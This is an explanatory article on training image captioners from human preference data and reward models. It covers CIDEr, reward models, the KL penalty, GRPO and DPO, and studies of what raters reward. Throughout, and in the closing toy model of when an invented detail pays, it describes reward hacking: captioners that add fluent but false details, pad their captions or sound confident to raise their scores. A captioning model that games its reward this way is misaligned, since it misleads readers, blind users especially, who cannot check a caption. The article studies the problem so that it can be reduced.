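# Human preference data for captioning, and reward models that favour fluent but unfaithful text

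## How captioners are trained on human judgements

A captioner is a model that describes images, videos or sounds in words. Image captions help people who cannot see the picture, and developers also use them to train larger models that handle both images and language. Many developers now finish a captioner's training with human judgements. People compare captions, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the captioner learns to write captions that the second model scores highly.

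*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) compares two captioners' output for a photograph of a woman on the phone. One produced "A woman is talking on a cell phone", which is true. The other produced "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", which is just as fluent and more detailed, but there is no bench in the photograph. The true caption scored 0.54 on CIDEr, an automatic metric then widely used to rank captioners, while the one with the bench scored 0.87. A captioner trained to raise such a score may therefore mention more objects that aren't in the image.

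A caption is *faithful* if every claim in it is true of the input, where a *claim* is the smallest part that a reader can judge true or false on its own, such as "the cup is red". It is *fluent* if it is grammatical, natural and coherent, whether or not it is true. An *omission* is an important fact that the caption leaves out. A *hallucination* is a claim that the input contradicts or does not support. For objects, the *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) distinguishes between those definitely absent from the picture and those that cannot be verified from it. *MOCHa* (Ben-Kish, Yanuka and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of unsupported detail from a standard captioner: "A pregnant mother fills coffee into her new white cup". A picture can hardly show whether the cup is new. After retraining against hallucination, the same captioner produced "Coffee being poured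 into a white cup on a wooden table".

### Imitation of reference captions

Formally, a captioner is a probability distribution over texts given an input. Write $x$ for the input, $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ for a caption of $T$ tokens (words or pieces of words), and $\theta$ for the captioner's parameters. The captioner assigns a probability to each next token given the input and the tokens so far, and the probability of the whole caption is the product:

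$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

The oldest way to train it is imitation. Developers collect reference captions, usually written by people, and adjust $\theta$ to make each reference $y^*$ as probable as possible. The loss is the cross-entropy:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid y^*_1, \dots, y^*_{t-1}, x)$$

The loss for a next word is 0.69 if the captioner gave that word a probability of 0.5, and 2.30 if it gave it 0.1. Captioners trained with this loss become fluent early. Rohrbach and colleagues followed one captioner through training and found that its errors at first resembled those of a model given only text, and later those of a model given only the image.

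Imitation has several faults. In training, the captioner always continues text written by a human, but in use it continues its own, so errors accumulate in a way that training never covered. Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016) discuss this mismatch, called exposure bias, in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CCCaption* that the human references also reflect the annotators' own preferences and expertise, and are often incomplete or wrong. Finally, the loss treats all references as equally good examples and includes no plausible captions marked as bad.

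### Training on a score: CIDEr and the policy gradient

The first remedy was to train captioners on the same score later used to evaluate them. *CIDEr* (Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh, 2014) introduced a metric of the same name that measures a caption's word overlap with a set of reference captions. The metric breaks each caption into runs of one to four words and gives more weight to runs that are rare across the dataset. It then computes the cosine similarity between the candidate's weighted counts and those of each reference, and averages the results. With 48 references per picture, CIDEr scores matched human judgements 84% of the time on which of two captions was closer to what most people had written.

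CIDEr is computed by counting words in a finished sentence, so it has no gradient that could flow back into $\theta$. Policy-gradient training gets round this. The captioner samples a caption $\hat{y}$, the metric returns a reward $r(x, \hat{y})$, and the update makes $\hat{y}$ more or less probable according to that reward:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\big(r(x,\hat{y}) - b\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x)\right]$$

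Here $J$ is the expected reward, $\nabla_\theta$ is the gradient with respect to the parameters, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over inputs and sampled captions, and $b$ is a baseline. Any baseline that does not depend on the sampled caption leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the probabilities of all captions sum to 1 and the gradient of a constant is zero. A good baseline reduces the noise in the gradient estimate. If all rewards are positive and $b = 0$, training pushes up the probability of every sampled caption, and the captioner learns only from differences in the size of the push.

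Self-critical sequence training (Rennie et al.) uses the score of the captioner's own greedy caption as the baseline. The captioner produces this caption by taking the most probable word at each step. Suppose the greedy caption is the plain sentence about the phone and scores 0.54, while the sampled caption mentions the bench and scores 0.87. The difference is +0.33, so the update makes every word of the sampled caption more probable, including "bench".

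On the public test server for MSCOCO, a large collection of captioned photographs, self-critical training raised the best CIDEr result from 104.9 to 114.7 (the scale there is a hundred times larger). It also has a strong tendency, with exceptions, to increase hallucination. Rohrbach and colleagues counted captions that named an object absent from the picture (their measure, CHAIR, is now a standard one). For a captioner called TopDown, self-critical training raised CIDEr from 107.6 to 117.2 and the share of such captions from 8.4% to 13.6%. Across the five captioners they compared with and without self-critical training, the share rose in three, stayed level in one and fell by a point in the other. *Let there be a clock on the beach* (2021) also reports that scores and hallucination rose together. Ben-Kish and colleagues list three more systems, all designed to hallucinate less. Self-critical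 training raised CIDEr in all three and hallucination in two. Rohrbach and colleagues suspect that CIDEr penalises a wrong object too lightly, which fits the arithmetic, since one false noun lowers the score only a little when the other words match.

In such a set-up CIDEr is a *proxy reward*, a score that training maximises in place of the quality people want. *Gaming* it, also known as reward hacking, means raising the proxy without raising that quality, or while lowering it. Vedantam and colleagues foresaw this in 2014 and published CIDEr-D, a version designed to be harder to game. It penalises captions whose length differs from the references', gives no extra credit for repeated phrases, and requires the right form of each word. These changes all guard against odd text, so a fluent caption that misdescribes the image can still pass.

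### From human choices to a reward

Another limitation of CIDEr is that it measures how closely a caption resembles what people typically write, which is slightly different from quality. Its designers warned that "What humans like often does not correspond to what is human-like." The next step was to ask people what they like. Sharma, Levinboim and colleagues (2019) were the first to train a captioner directly on human caption ratings, in *Reinforcing an Image Caption Generator Using Off-Line Human Feedback*. They also gave practical reasons for using ratings. A rating is cheaper to collect than a written caption, and averaging several raters reduces noise. Low ratings also mark the mistakes that captioners are prone to make, which reference captions never do.

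People find it easier to compare two captions than to give one a mark, so much of this work uses *preference pairs*: two captions of one input, with a label for the one that a rater preferred. A *reward model* is a model trained on human judgements to give an input and caption a score $r_\phi(x, y)$, where $\phi$ stands for its parameters. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model. If $y_w$ is the preferred caption and $y_l$ the other, then

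$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_\phi(x, y_w)}}{e^{r_\phi(x, y_w)} + e^{r_\phi(x, y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)$$

where $\succ$ means "is preferred to" and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Equal scores mean an even chance. A difference of 1 means a 73% chance that a rater picks the higher-scored caption, and a difference of 2 means 88%. Training minimises the average surprise at the raters' actual choices:

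$$L(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)\right]$$

The loss is 0.31 for a pair that the model ranks correctly by a margin of 1, and 1.31 for a pair that it ranks incorrectly by the same margin.

Zhang, Shu and colleagues (2023) applied this loss to captions in *Filter & Align*. Trained labellers ranked eight to ten captions for each of 1,000 MSCOCO photographs, which yields at most 28 pairs per photograph for eight captions and 45 for ten. For the reward model, the researchers froze BLIP, an existing image-and-text network, and trained a small network on top to turn its output into a single score. They used the scores to filter training data rather than to tune a captioner directly, but the loss is the same in either use.

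The formula has two consequences for faithfulness. First, it uses only the differences between scores for captions of the same input. Adding a constant to every score for one photograph therefore doesn't change the loss, and a 3.1 for one photograph can't be compared with a 2.4 for another. Second, the label doesn't record why the rater chose a caption. If the bench caption wins, the loss is the same whether the rater enjoyed the extra detail or never looked for the bench. Suppose raters choose the more vivid of two captions 60% of the time. The best-fitting score difference is then $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$, which looks like a mild preference.

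### The KL penalty

A reward model has learned from a limited range of captions, and its scores mean little far outside that range. Developers therefore pay the captioner for reward and charge it for distance from where it started:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[r_\phi(x, y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The captioner $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over captions written by the current captioner, $\pi_\theta$. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they differ more. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily this divergence is penalised.

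This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r_\phi(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the ideal captioner under the penalty and $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The formula shows how a mild preference among raters can become a strong one in the captioner. In the earlier example, raters choose the vivid caption 60% of the time. If the starting captioner is equally likely to write either caption, then at $\beta = 1$ the ideal captioner favours the vivid one by 1.5 to 1, the same odds as the raters. At $\beta = 0.1$ the exponent is ten times larger and the odds are $1.5^{10}$, about 58 to 1.

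Ben-Kish and colleagues measured what happens when a captioner is trained without the penalty. Their automatic reward favoured captions that did not contradict the reference captions and that resembled them in meaning. The probability of contradiction, as judged by a separate language model, was 0.244 for the starting captioner, 0.206 after training with the penalty and 0.135 after training without it. The unpenalised captioner avoided contradiction largely by leaving out detail. The starting captioner had described a still life as "a painting of oranges and a silver pitcher on a table", hallucinating the silver pitcher, while the unpenalised one wrote "a painting of some items". Training without the penalty lowered the CIDEr score from 138.4 to 98.9, while training with it raised the score to 139.6.

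However, the penalty depends on how far the captioner has moved from the starting captioner, not on whether its captions are true. It therefore does very little to discourage a hallucination that was already probable under the starting captioner.

### Group-normalised rewards

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), long the standard algorithm for this stage, takes its baseline from a separate value model that learns to predict the reward. That model is usually about as large as the one in training. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a project on mathematical reasoning in language models, introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which drops it. For each input, GRPO samples a group of $G$ outputs, scores them all, and gives output $i$ the advantage

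$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. Captioning researchers had been moving the same way. Luo (2020), in *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training*, got better results at no extra cost by replacing the greedy baseline, and *Towards Retrieval-Augmented Architectures for Image Captioning* (2024) takes the mean CIDEr of the sampled captions as its baseline. The full GRPO objective adds a limit on the size of each step, and the KL penalty:

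$$g_{i,t} = \min\big(\rho_{i,t} A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big), \qquad J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\bar{g}\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \| \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $g_{i,t}$ is the contribution of token $t$ in caption $i$, and $\bar{g}$ averages these contributions over the tokens of each caption and then over the $G$ captions. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's probability under the current captioner divided by its probability under the version that sampled it. The clip function keeps this ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, which limits how much one batch of samples can change the captioner.

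If four captions of a photograph earn rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Rewards of 0.62, 0.64, 0.66 and 0.68 give the same advantages. Dividing by the standard deviation conveniently makes training insensitive to the scale of the reward, but it also means that when four captions are about equally good, any small bias that separates their scores affects training as much as a large difference in quality would. Every token in a caption also receives the same $A_i$, including tokens that describe invented details.

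Captioning researchers currently use GRPO. *VCap* (2026) applies it to both image and video captioners, and treats it as replaceable by any algorithm that accepts one reward score per caption. *Where Do Long Captions Fail?* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses GRPO with a KL penalty for long, detailed descriptions.

### Preference training without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), from Rafailov and colleagues, skips the separate reward model. It starts from the exact solution of the KL-penalised problem and turns it round, so that the reward appears in terms of the captioner:

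$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ would be hopeless to compute, since it sums over every possible caption. But Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same input, and there $Z(x)$ cancels. So drop $Z(x)$, put the captioner in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of the ideal one, and call the result $s_\theta$:

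$$s_\theta(x, y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

With $s_\theta$ as the score, the Bradley-Terry loss runs directly on preference pairs and trains the captioner itself:

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x, y_w) - s_\theta(x, y_l)\big)\right]$$

Training raises the probability of the preferred caption relative to the starting captioner, lowers that of the rejected one, and takes the largest steps on pairs the captioner currently orders wrongly. DPO is stable and takes little compute because it does not sample captions during training. The captioner still learns the raters' tastes. At $\beta = 0.1$, a captioner that fits a 60% preference exactly must again shift the odds between the two captions by a factor of 58. Because the reward is now implicit in the captioner, developers have no separate scorer to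 examine before training begins.

### Precision and recall over claims

All these methods work with one number per caption, or one choice per pair. Accuracy and coverage are two quantities. Tang and colleagues write them as set formulas. Let $B_x$ be the set of facts in the image and $B_y$ the set of facts that the caption asserts:

$$\text{correctness} = \frac{|B_x \cap B_y|}{|B_y|}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{|B_x \cap B_y|}{|B_x|}$$

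Precision is the share of a caption's claims that are true, and recall is the share of the important facts in the photograph that the caption covers. Hallucinations lower precision, and omissions lower recall. Evaluators usually work from a list of important facts because nobody can list every fact in a photograph.

Say a caption makes 10 claims, of which 8 are true, and covers 6 of 12 important facts. (The other two true claims concern things that are not on the list.) Its precision is 8/10 = 0.80 and its recall is 6/12 = 0.50. Now the captioner adds four claims, of which one is true and covers a new fact. Precision falls to 9/14 = 0.64 and recall rises to 7/12 = 0.58. Whether the caption has improved depends on the formula that joins the two numbers:

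| Single score | Before | After | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall alone | 0.50 | 0.58 | better |
| 80% recall, 20% precision | 0.56 | 0.60 | better |
| Harmonic mean (F1) | 0.615 | 0.612 | slightly worse |
| Plain average | 0.65 | 0.61 | worse |
| Precision alone | 0.80 | 0.64 | worse |

With a weighted average, the result reverses when recall carries about 65% of the weight. A designer who writes such a formula has to pick that weight explicitly. A *holistic reward* gives a whole caption one score without showing which claims raised or lowered it. It also gives recall an implicit weight, but that weight results from thousands of raters' choices rather than a designer's decision.

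Tang and colleagues trained a captioner with a reward that counted only how many questions about the image a reader could answer from the caption. The reward kept climbing, but correctness dropped markedly in the later stages of training. They attribute this to the captioner learning to answer the questions while also adding details that no question tested, so false claims there weren't penalised. Hu and colleagues note that a longer caption can also collect more coverage reward, so they subtract a penalty once a caption exceeds a length budget based on the number of claims in its reference.

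## What people reward when they compare captions

A reward model learns from the choices raters made, which may differ from the choices its developers hoped for. If raters pick the more detailed of two captions without checking the details, the model learns to give detailed captions higher scores. Raters' choices depend heavily on the question they are asked, and developers have asked very different questions.

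### What developers ask raters

Sharma and colleagues trained their captioner on Caption-Quality, a dataset Google researchers had originally built to train models to estimate caption quality. Its training set has about 130,000 rated captions, all generated by captioning models, with an average of 4.5 per image. Ten raters judged each caption by answering one yes-or-no question, "Is this a good caption for the image?" The caption's score is the share of yes answers, rounded to one of nine levels between 0 and 1.

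Each rater had to decide what "good" meant. A "no" could mean that the caption was false, vague or badly written, and the score doesn't separate these. Averaging ten answers reduces noise, but it can hide a correct objection. Suppose a caption contains one invented detail, each rater has a 30% chance of spotting it, and only those who spot it answer "no". There is a 97% chance that at least one of the ten spots it, but the caption still scores about 0.7, which is higher than the score of a true but dull caption that half the raters reject.

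Zhang and colleagues gave their labellers more guidance for COCO-HF, the set of ranked captions for 1,000 photographs that they used to train a reward model. Some of the captions came from MSCOCO's human writers, some from captioning models, and some from annotators who rewrote a caption while looking at the photograph. The labellers compared two captions at a time on four criteria:

- **Accuracy:** the caption matches the photograph and makes nothing up.
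- **Completeness:** it covers the main objects.
- **Vividness:** it gives details of those objects, such as their number, appearance and actions.
- **Context:** it mentions the background and "the atmosphere that the image conveys or implies".

Of the four criteria, only accuracy concerns truth, and the other three favour captions that say more. A caption can gain as much in vividness from an invented detail as it loses in accuracy, and it gains overall if the labeller misses the error. Atmosphere is also hard to verify.

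The instructions in *CapArena* (Cheng, Song and colleagues, 2025) put far more weight on truth. The researchers wanted to rank 14 vision-language models (models that take images and text and produce text) and human writers on long, detailed descriptions. They first asked annotators to mark each description from 1 to 5, but most descriptions covered the main content of the image, so annotators struggled to choose a mark and often disagreed. The researchers then switched to pairwise comparisons, with ties allowed.

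Under CapArena's guidelines, annotators should penalise a caption significantly for describing things that are clearly absent from the image. The guidelines also state that longer captions "are not inherently better", that wordiness should count against a caption, and that the shorter of two equally informative captions is better or at least no worse. Annotators should consider both precision and informativeness, since calling an otter "a small animal" is precise but less informative than calling it an otter. They should also imagine describing the image to someone with a visual impairment, and ask what picture the caption alone would bring to mind.

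The annotators were graduate students in natural language processing, including the first four authors. They cast 6,522 votes between October 2024 and February 2025 and spent an average of 142 seconds on each, long enough to do some checking. In several published examples, they voted against captions that contained errors or guesses. For a photograph of a car showroom, they rejected a caption that took the cars parked outside as a sign of "a large inventory", and called this baseless speculation. In another photograph, a large dog sits on someone's lap and hides the person's upper body. OpenAI's GPT-4o described a person with the head of a dog, and lost to a caption that described the scene correctly.

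### How well raters agree, and what agrees with them

Different annotators judged a random sample of 400 pairs, and their agreement was 0.782. In a second comparison that allowed ties, agreement was 0.683. It was 0.810 for pairs of models far apart in the ranking and 0.620 for the most closely matched pairs. Cheng and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement to differing views about which parts of an image deserve emphasis, rather than to mistakes.

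They then tested how well automatic scores reproduce the human votes. The scores came from older metrics and from *judge models*, which are general vision-language models prompted to score or check captions. The judge models received instructions similar to the annotators'. In the table below, the first column of figures is the share of individual comparisons on which the method and the human vote agree. The second is the rank correlation between the method's ranking of the models and the ranking from the votes, where 1 is a perfect match.

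| Method | Agreement on single pairs | Correlation of model rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Another human annotator | 0.683 | |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.628 | 0.930 |
| GPT-4o as judge, with a human reference caption | 0.627 | 0.943 |
| Always choose the longer caption | 0.585 | 0.710 |
| METEOR (word overlap, allowing synonyms) | 0.576 | 0.785 |
| VDC-Score (questions drawn from a reference caption) | 0.557 | 0.890 |
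| CIDEr | 0.384 | −0.279 |
| CLIPScore (similarity of image and text in a matching network) | 0.325 | −0.574 |

GPT-4o nearly matches a human annotator at judging single pairs of captions, and its mistakes mostly cancel out over many pairs, so it ranks models almost as humans do. Cheng and colleagues therefore built CapArena-Auto, an automatic version of the benchmark. GPT-4o compares a new captioner's descriptions of 600 images with those of three baseline models, using a human description to help it judge. The captioner gains a point for each win and loses one for each defeat. A full test costs about $4.

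CIDEr and CLIPScore rank captions partly in the reverse order of human preference. CIDEr relies on matching sequences of words, which rarely recur across long, free-form descriptions.

The length rule matches the human votes more often than any metric in the study except the judge models, even though it doesn't use the image and the annotators were told that longer is not better. One innocent explanation is that stronger models write fuller descriptions, so length and quality go together. The ranking column gives some support to this, because the length rule overrates and underrates particular models much more than GPT-4o does, so the annotators can't simply have been counting words. But we can't tell from the votes alone how much of the overlap comes from a preference for length and how much from a preference for the information that longer captions often contain.

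### Length without information

In *When More Words Say Less* (January 2026), Kapur, Hawkins and Kreiss separated length from information in an experiment. They took 5,000 MSCOCO photographs, each with five human captions, and had GPT-4o-mini write two longer captions for each photograph. The *verbose* version restates one human caption in more words without adding information. The *composite* version merges the details of all five. For a photograph of three girls playing a video game, the verbose version begins "In the current situation, there are a total of three girls". The composite adds that the girls are young, sit next to each other and are using a Nintendo Wii with wheels.

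Thirty people recruited online each saw 30 photographs, each with two descriptions, and chose the description they would want if they could not see the picture. The researchers selected verbose and composite texts of matching length. With length held constant in the analysis, participants preferred the composite to the original caption (logistic regression coefficient 1.85, p = 0.01) and to the verbose version (1.40, p < 0.001). Neither word frequency nor reading difficulty explained the choices. A second study, in which participants chose the description that was more specific about the image, produced the same ranking.

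So people can tell information from padding, but the instructions warned participants that a long description can tell the reader less than a short one, and asked them to bear this in mind. Kapur and colleagues added the warning because raters in annotation work are known to use length as a shortcut. The experiment therefore shows what people choose after a warning, and is weaker evidence of what an unwarned rater would choose after comparing dozens of pairs.

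The researchers also measured specificity automatically. They used CLIPScore to compare each description with all 5,000 photographs and recorded where its own photograph ranked. A rank closer to first means a more specific description.

| Description | Average rank of the right photograph |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, describing the photograph directly | 7.9 |
| Composite | 12.2 |
| Original human caption | 26.8 |
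| Verbose | 34.2 |

Among the original human captions, longer ones were more specific. The verbose texts and GPT-4o-mini's own descriptions showed no such trend, and longer composites were slightly less specific. When the researchers asked GPT-4o-mini to be as concise as possible, its descriptions became shorter and more specific. Descriptions written under a hard limit of 200 characters were less specific than the concise ones, even at the same length. Length is therefore a fair sign of information in human captions, but a poor one in the model-written captions that a reward model has to score during training.

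None of this tests whether people reward accuracy, because the details in the composites came from human captions and participants rarely had a false one to reject. Kapur and colleagues planted errors in 37 composites they had checked by hand, and the average rank worsened from 17.1 to 30.9, but this tested the automatic measure, and no participants judged the altered captions.

### Longer captions win despite a warning

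*MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026) reports a rater study that bears more directly on invented detail. MONET is an open dataset of 103.8 million captioned images for training image generators. The researchers chose four captioning models for it after a trial on 100 images, then ran a human study to check the choice. The study used 5,000 images with five captions each: the original text from the web and one caption from each model. Florence-2-Large writes short captions, while ShareGPT4V-7B, InternVL3-8B and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite write long ones, Gemini's being the longest. Raters saw an image with two of its five captions in shuffled order and said whether one was better, both were good, or neither was accurate.

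The instructions to raters covered accuracy, hallucinations, completeness, specificity and objectivity, and called for special care with longer captions, which "may sound detailed but include fabricated content". The votes were converted to Elo scores, a rating system from chess that gives more credit for beating a strong opponent. The long captions from Gemini and InternVL3-8B scored higher than the short ones from Florence-2-Large and the original web texts.

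This could mean that raters ignored the warning, or that they followed it and still found the longer captions good. It's unclear which, because the researchers did not separately check how accurate the winning captions were. The researchers also say that the competing web texts are often unreliable and sometimes describe something else entirely, so a long caption with one error might still be the better choice. They discarded every "neither" vote, including those from raters who found both captions inaccurate.

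There is still some reason to doubt the winning captions. Raters were instructed to favour captions that stick to what is visible, but Gemini's caption for a painting of a stormy sea ends by saying that the scene "evokes a feeling of atmospheric drama". Another published example is a family photograph. The web caption describes a baby nursing while the father and brother look on, whereas Gemini's much longer and more tender caption describes the brother holding the baby while both parents look on. A rater would have to study the photograph to tell which is right.

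The researchers paid raters $6 an hour and capped the total at $300, enough for about 50 hours. They told raters to stop when their time ran out rather than work through the whole pool. At CapArena's pace of 142 seconds a vote, 50 hours allows roughly 1,270 votes, or one for every four images.

Long captions tend to contain more false claims. Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2024), in *From Descriptive Richness to Bias*, compared ordinary MSCOCO captions with three sets that language models had enriched, all for MSCOCO training images. They measured how many of the objects in each image the caption mentioned, and used CHAIR to count the objects it mentioned that weren't there.

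| Captions | Average length (tokens) | Objects covered | Captions naming an absent object | Mentioned objects that are absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSCOCO, by people | 11.3 | 42.6% | 0% | 0% |
| CapsFusion | 16.9 | 44.6% | 3.5% | 2.2% |
| FuseCap | 39.8 | 59.4% | 9.2% | 4.0% |
| ShareGPT4V | 166.1 | 61.7% | 20.7% | 5.7% |

The zeros in the first row are built in because CHAIR treats any object in the human captions as present. CHAIR also covers only 80 kinds of object and ignores wrong colours, actions and positions, so the true error rates are probably higher. The trend among the other three sets is still clear. A rater who reasonably prefers coverage will tend to prefer captions from the lower rows, which contain more hallucinations, even if the rater doesn't like false claims.

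The last column also suggests how much work checking takes. About one in 18 objects mentioned in the ShareGPT4V captions is not in the image. A rater who checks objects one by one will mostly find that they are present, and may well stop before reaching one that isn't.

### Confident wording

Some evidence comes from text-only work with the language models of 2023. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, mostly written by language models. One group of crowdworkers marked each text for ten kinds of error. A second group gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they liked. The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing to answer lowered it most. Factual errors lowered it much less, as did statements that misrepresented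 the source material, which are the nearest equivalent to a caption that misdescribes its image.

In a further experiment, hidden instructions told the models to answer either with authority and persuasion or with caution and uncertainty. Crowdworkers marked errors in 1,500 of the responses, and the researchers carefully marked 300 of these themselves to estimate the true error rates. The crowdworkers found too few factual errors overall, and missed more in assertive texts than in cautious ones. They even reported more factual errors in the cautious texts than in texts with no instruction about tone, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious texts. Overall quality scores rose with perceived assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68), but this may partly be because better answers also sound surer.

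Captions might be less vulnerable because the evidence for a caption is on the screen next to it, while a crowdworker has to look things up to check a product description. Hosking and colleagues found that agreement between crowdworkers was lowest for factual errors (0.64, against 0.94 for refusals), and suggest that checking facts takes more effort. But a long caption of a busy photograph also takes effort to check, and model-written captions of this kind rarely sound unsure.

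Asking a separate question about accuracy may not solve the problem. As an attention check in the same study, the researchers showed crowdworkers some texts that answered a different request. These texts were off topic but no less factual than the others, and the instructions said to judge facts in absolute terms. Crowdworkers still marked them as less factual, apparently because their general impression of the text influenced their answers about errors.

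### Raters who score accuracy separately

Separate questions can work well when trained raters use a detailed rubric. *Transparent Human Evaluation for Image Captioning* (Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2021) introduced THumB, which gives a caption one mark from 1 to 5 for precision and another for recall. The total is the average of the two, minus small penalties for poor fluency, wordiness or offensive language. The researchers scored five captions for each of 500 MSCOCO images, one written by a person and four by captioning models, without knowing the source of each caption.

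The rubric makes raters think about individual claims. A caption loses a precision mark for a detail the image doesn't establish, even if the detail might be true. "A little girl is blow drying her hair on a couch" scored 4 because the photograph doesn't show clearly whether she is on a couch. To avoid punishing a mistake twice, raters mentally correct it before they mark recall. If a caption calls an otter a dog, they lower its precision score, then mark recall as if the caption read "otter".

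| Captions by | Precision | Recall | Fluency penalty | Total | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.82 | 4.35 | 0.019 | 4.56 | 111.5 |
| VinVL-large | 4.54 | 3.97 | 0.005 | 4.25 | 141.8 |
| VinVL-base | 4.47 | 3.95 | 0.001 | 4.21 | 138.4 |
| Unified-VLP | 4.35 | 3.77 | 0.004 | 4.06 | 128.5 |
| Up-Down | 4.29 | 3.50 | 0.014 | 3.88 | 110.7 |

The human captions scored highest on both main measures, while CIDEr ranked three of the four models above them. Fluency scores differed little, and the human captions had the largest fluency penalty. By 2021, then, raters comparing captions from good models had few differences in grammar to judge, but the captions still varied in how much detail they gave and whether it was true.

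Agreement on the marks was high, with a kappa of 0.86 for precision and 0.82 for recall (kappa corrects for agreement by chance, and 1 is perfect). These figures somewhat overstate the scheme's reliability. The second rater saw the first rater's marks and changed them where necessary, which makes agreement more likely than if both had marked independently. All the raters were authors of the paper and had written the rubric. The captions they rated were also mostly a single short sentence with a handful of claims, whereas a ShareGPT4V caption runs to well over a hundred words.

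Even THumB can rank a false caption above a true one. In an example from Kasai and colleagues, "there is something on something" earns 5 for precision and 1 for recall, while a caption that mistakes the otter for a dog but describes the beach and the frisbees well earns 3 and 5. The averages are 3 and 4, so the mistaken caption wins, as the researchers intended. Most people would probably agree, since the vague caption is useless. THumB records both marks separately, so a developer can see that the winner was wrong about the animal and can weight precision more heavily. A vote for the better caption does not record that information. Some developers who collect only votes try to compensate in their instructions. The makers of the image-and-text assistant LLaVA-RLHF, for example, told raters to put honesty first. Other developers ask raters to mark the sentence that is wrong.

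### When does an invented detail pay?

A small model helps to connect these findings. It is only an illustration, and its numbers do not come from any study. Say an invented detail gains a caption 1 point if the rater doesn't notice that it is false, because it makes the caption seem richer. If the rater does notice, it costs $c$ points. If $p$ is the chance that the rater notices, the average gain is

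$$(1-p) - p\,c = 1 - p(1+c)$$

The expected gain from inventing a detail is positive whenever $p < 1/(1+c)$, where $p$ is the probability that raters catch the falsehood and $c$ is the ratio of the penalty for a detected falsehood to the reward for an undetected one. To remove that gain, raters must catch at least one invented detail in four when $c = 3$, but only one in ten when $c = 9$.

Captioners more often guess than invent from nothing, however. A captioner that sees a kitchen may add a kettle because kitchens usually have one. Let $q$ be the chance that the guess is right, and let a true detail also gain 1 point. The average gain becomes

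$$q + (1-q)\big[1 - p(1+c)\big] = 1 - (1-q)\,p\,(1+c)$$

and guessing pays when $p < 1/\big[(1-q)(1+c)\big]$. The table gives the share of false details that raters must catch before guessing stops paying.

| Cost of a noticed error | Always false | Right half the time | Right three times in four |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c = 1$ | 50% | 100% | impossible |
| $c = 3$ | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| $c = 9$ | 10% | 20% | 40% |

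For guesses that are right three times in four, a penalty of 3 is only just enough to offset the gain from guessing, even if raters catch every error, and a penalty of 1 is never enough. This is a problem for developers because raters are least likely to notice plausible errors, such as a caption that mentions a kettle in a kitchen that has none.

Instructions such as CapArena's should raise $c$, and they probably raise $p$ too because they tell raters to look for errors. A longer caption lowers $p$ if raters get no extra time to check the additional claims, and Hosking and colleagues' results suggest that a confident tone also lowers it. Neither CapArena nor MONET estimates $p$, because neither planted known errors in captions and counted how many the raters caught. That experiment would be fairly cheap, and a developer would learn more about a set of preference data from it than from the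 agreement rate, since two raters can agree when both have missed the same false detail.

### Readers who cannot check

For a blind reader, $p$ can be close to zero. CapArena's guidelines and Kapur and colleagues' question both ask sighted people to imagine that they, or someone else, can't see the image, but they look at it while they choose.

For *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*, MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues (2016) sat with six blind or nearly blind Twitter users, who depend on captions, as each went through 14 tweets with images. Most of the captions came from Microsoft's captioning software of the time, and four of the 14 were completely wrong. The researchers told participants that a computer had written the captions and that some would be wrong. Many captions began with a statement of confidence, such as "I'm not really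 confident, but I think it's".

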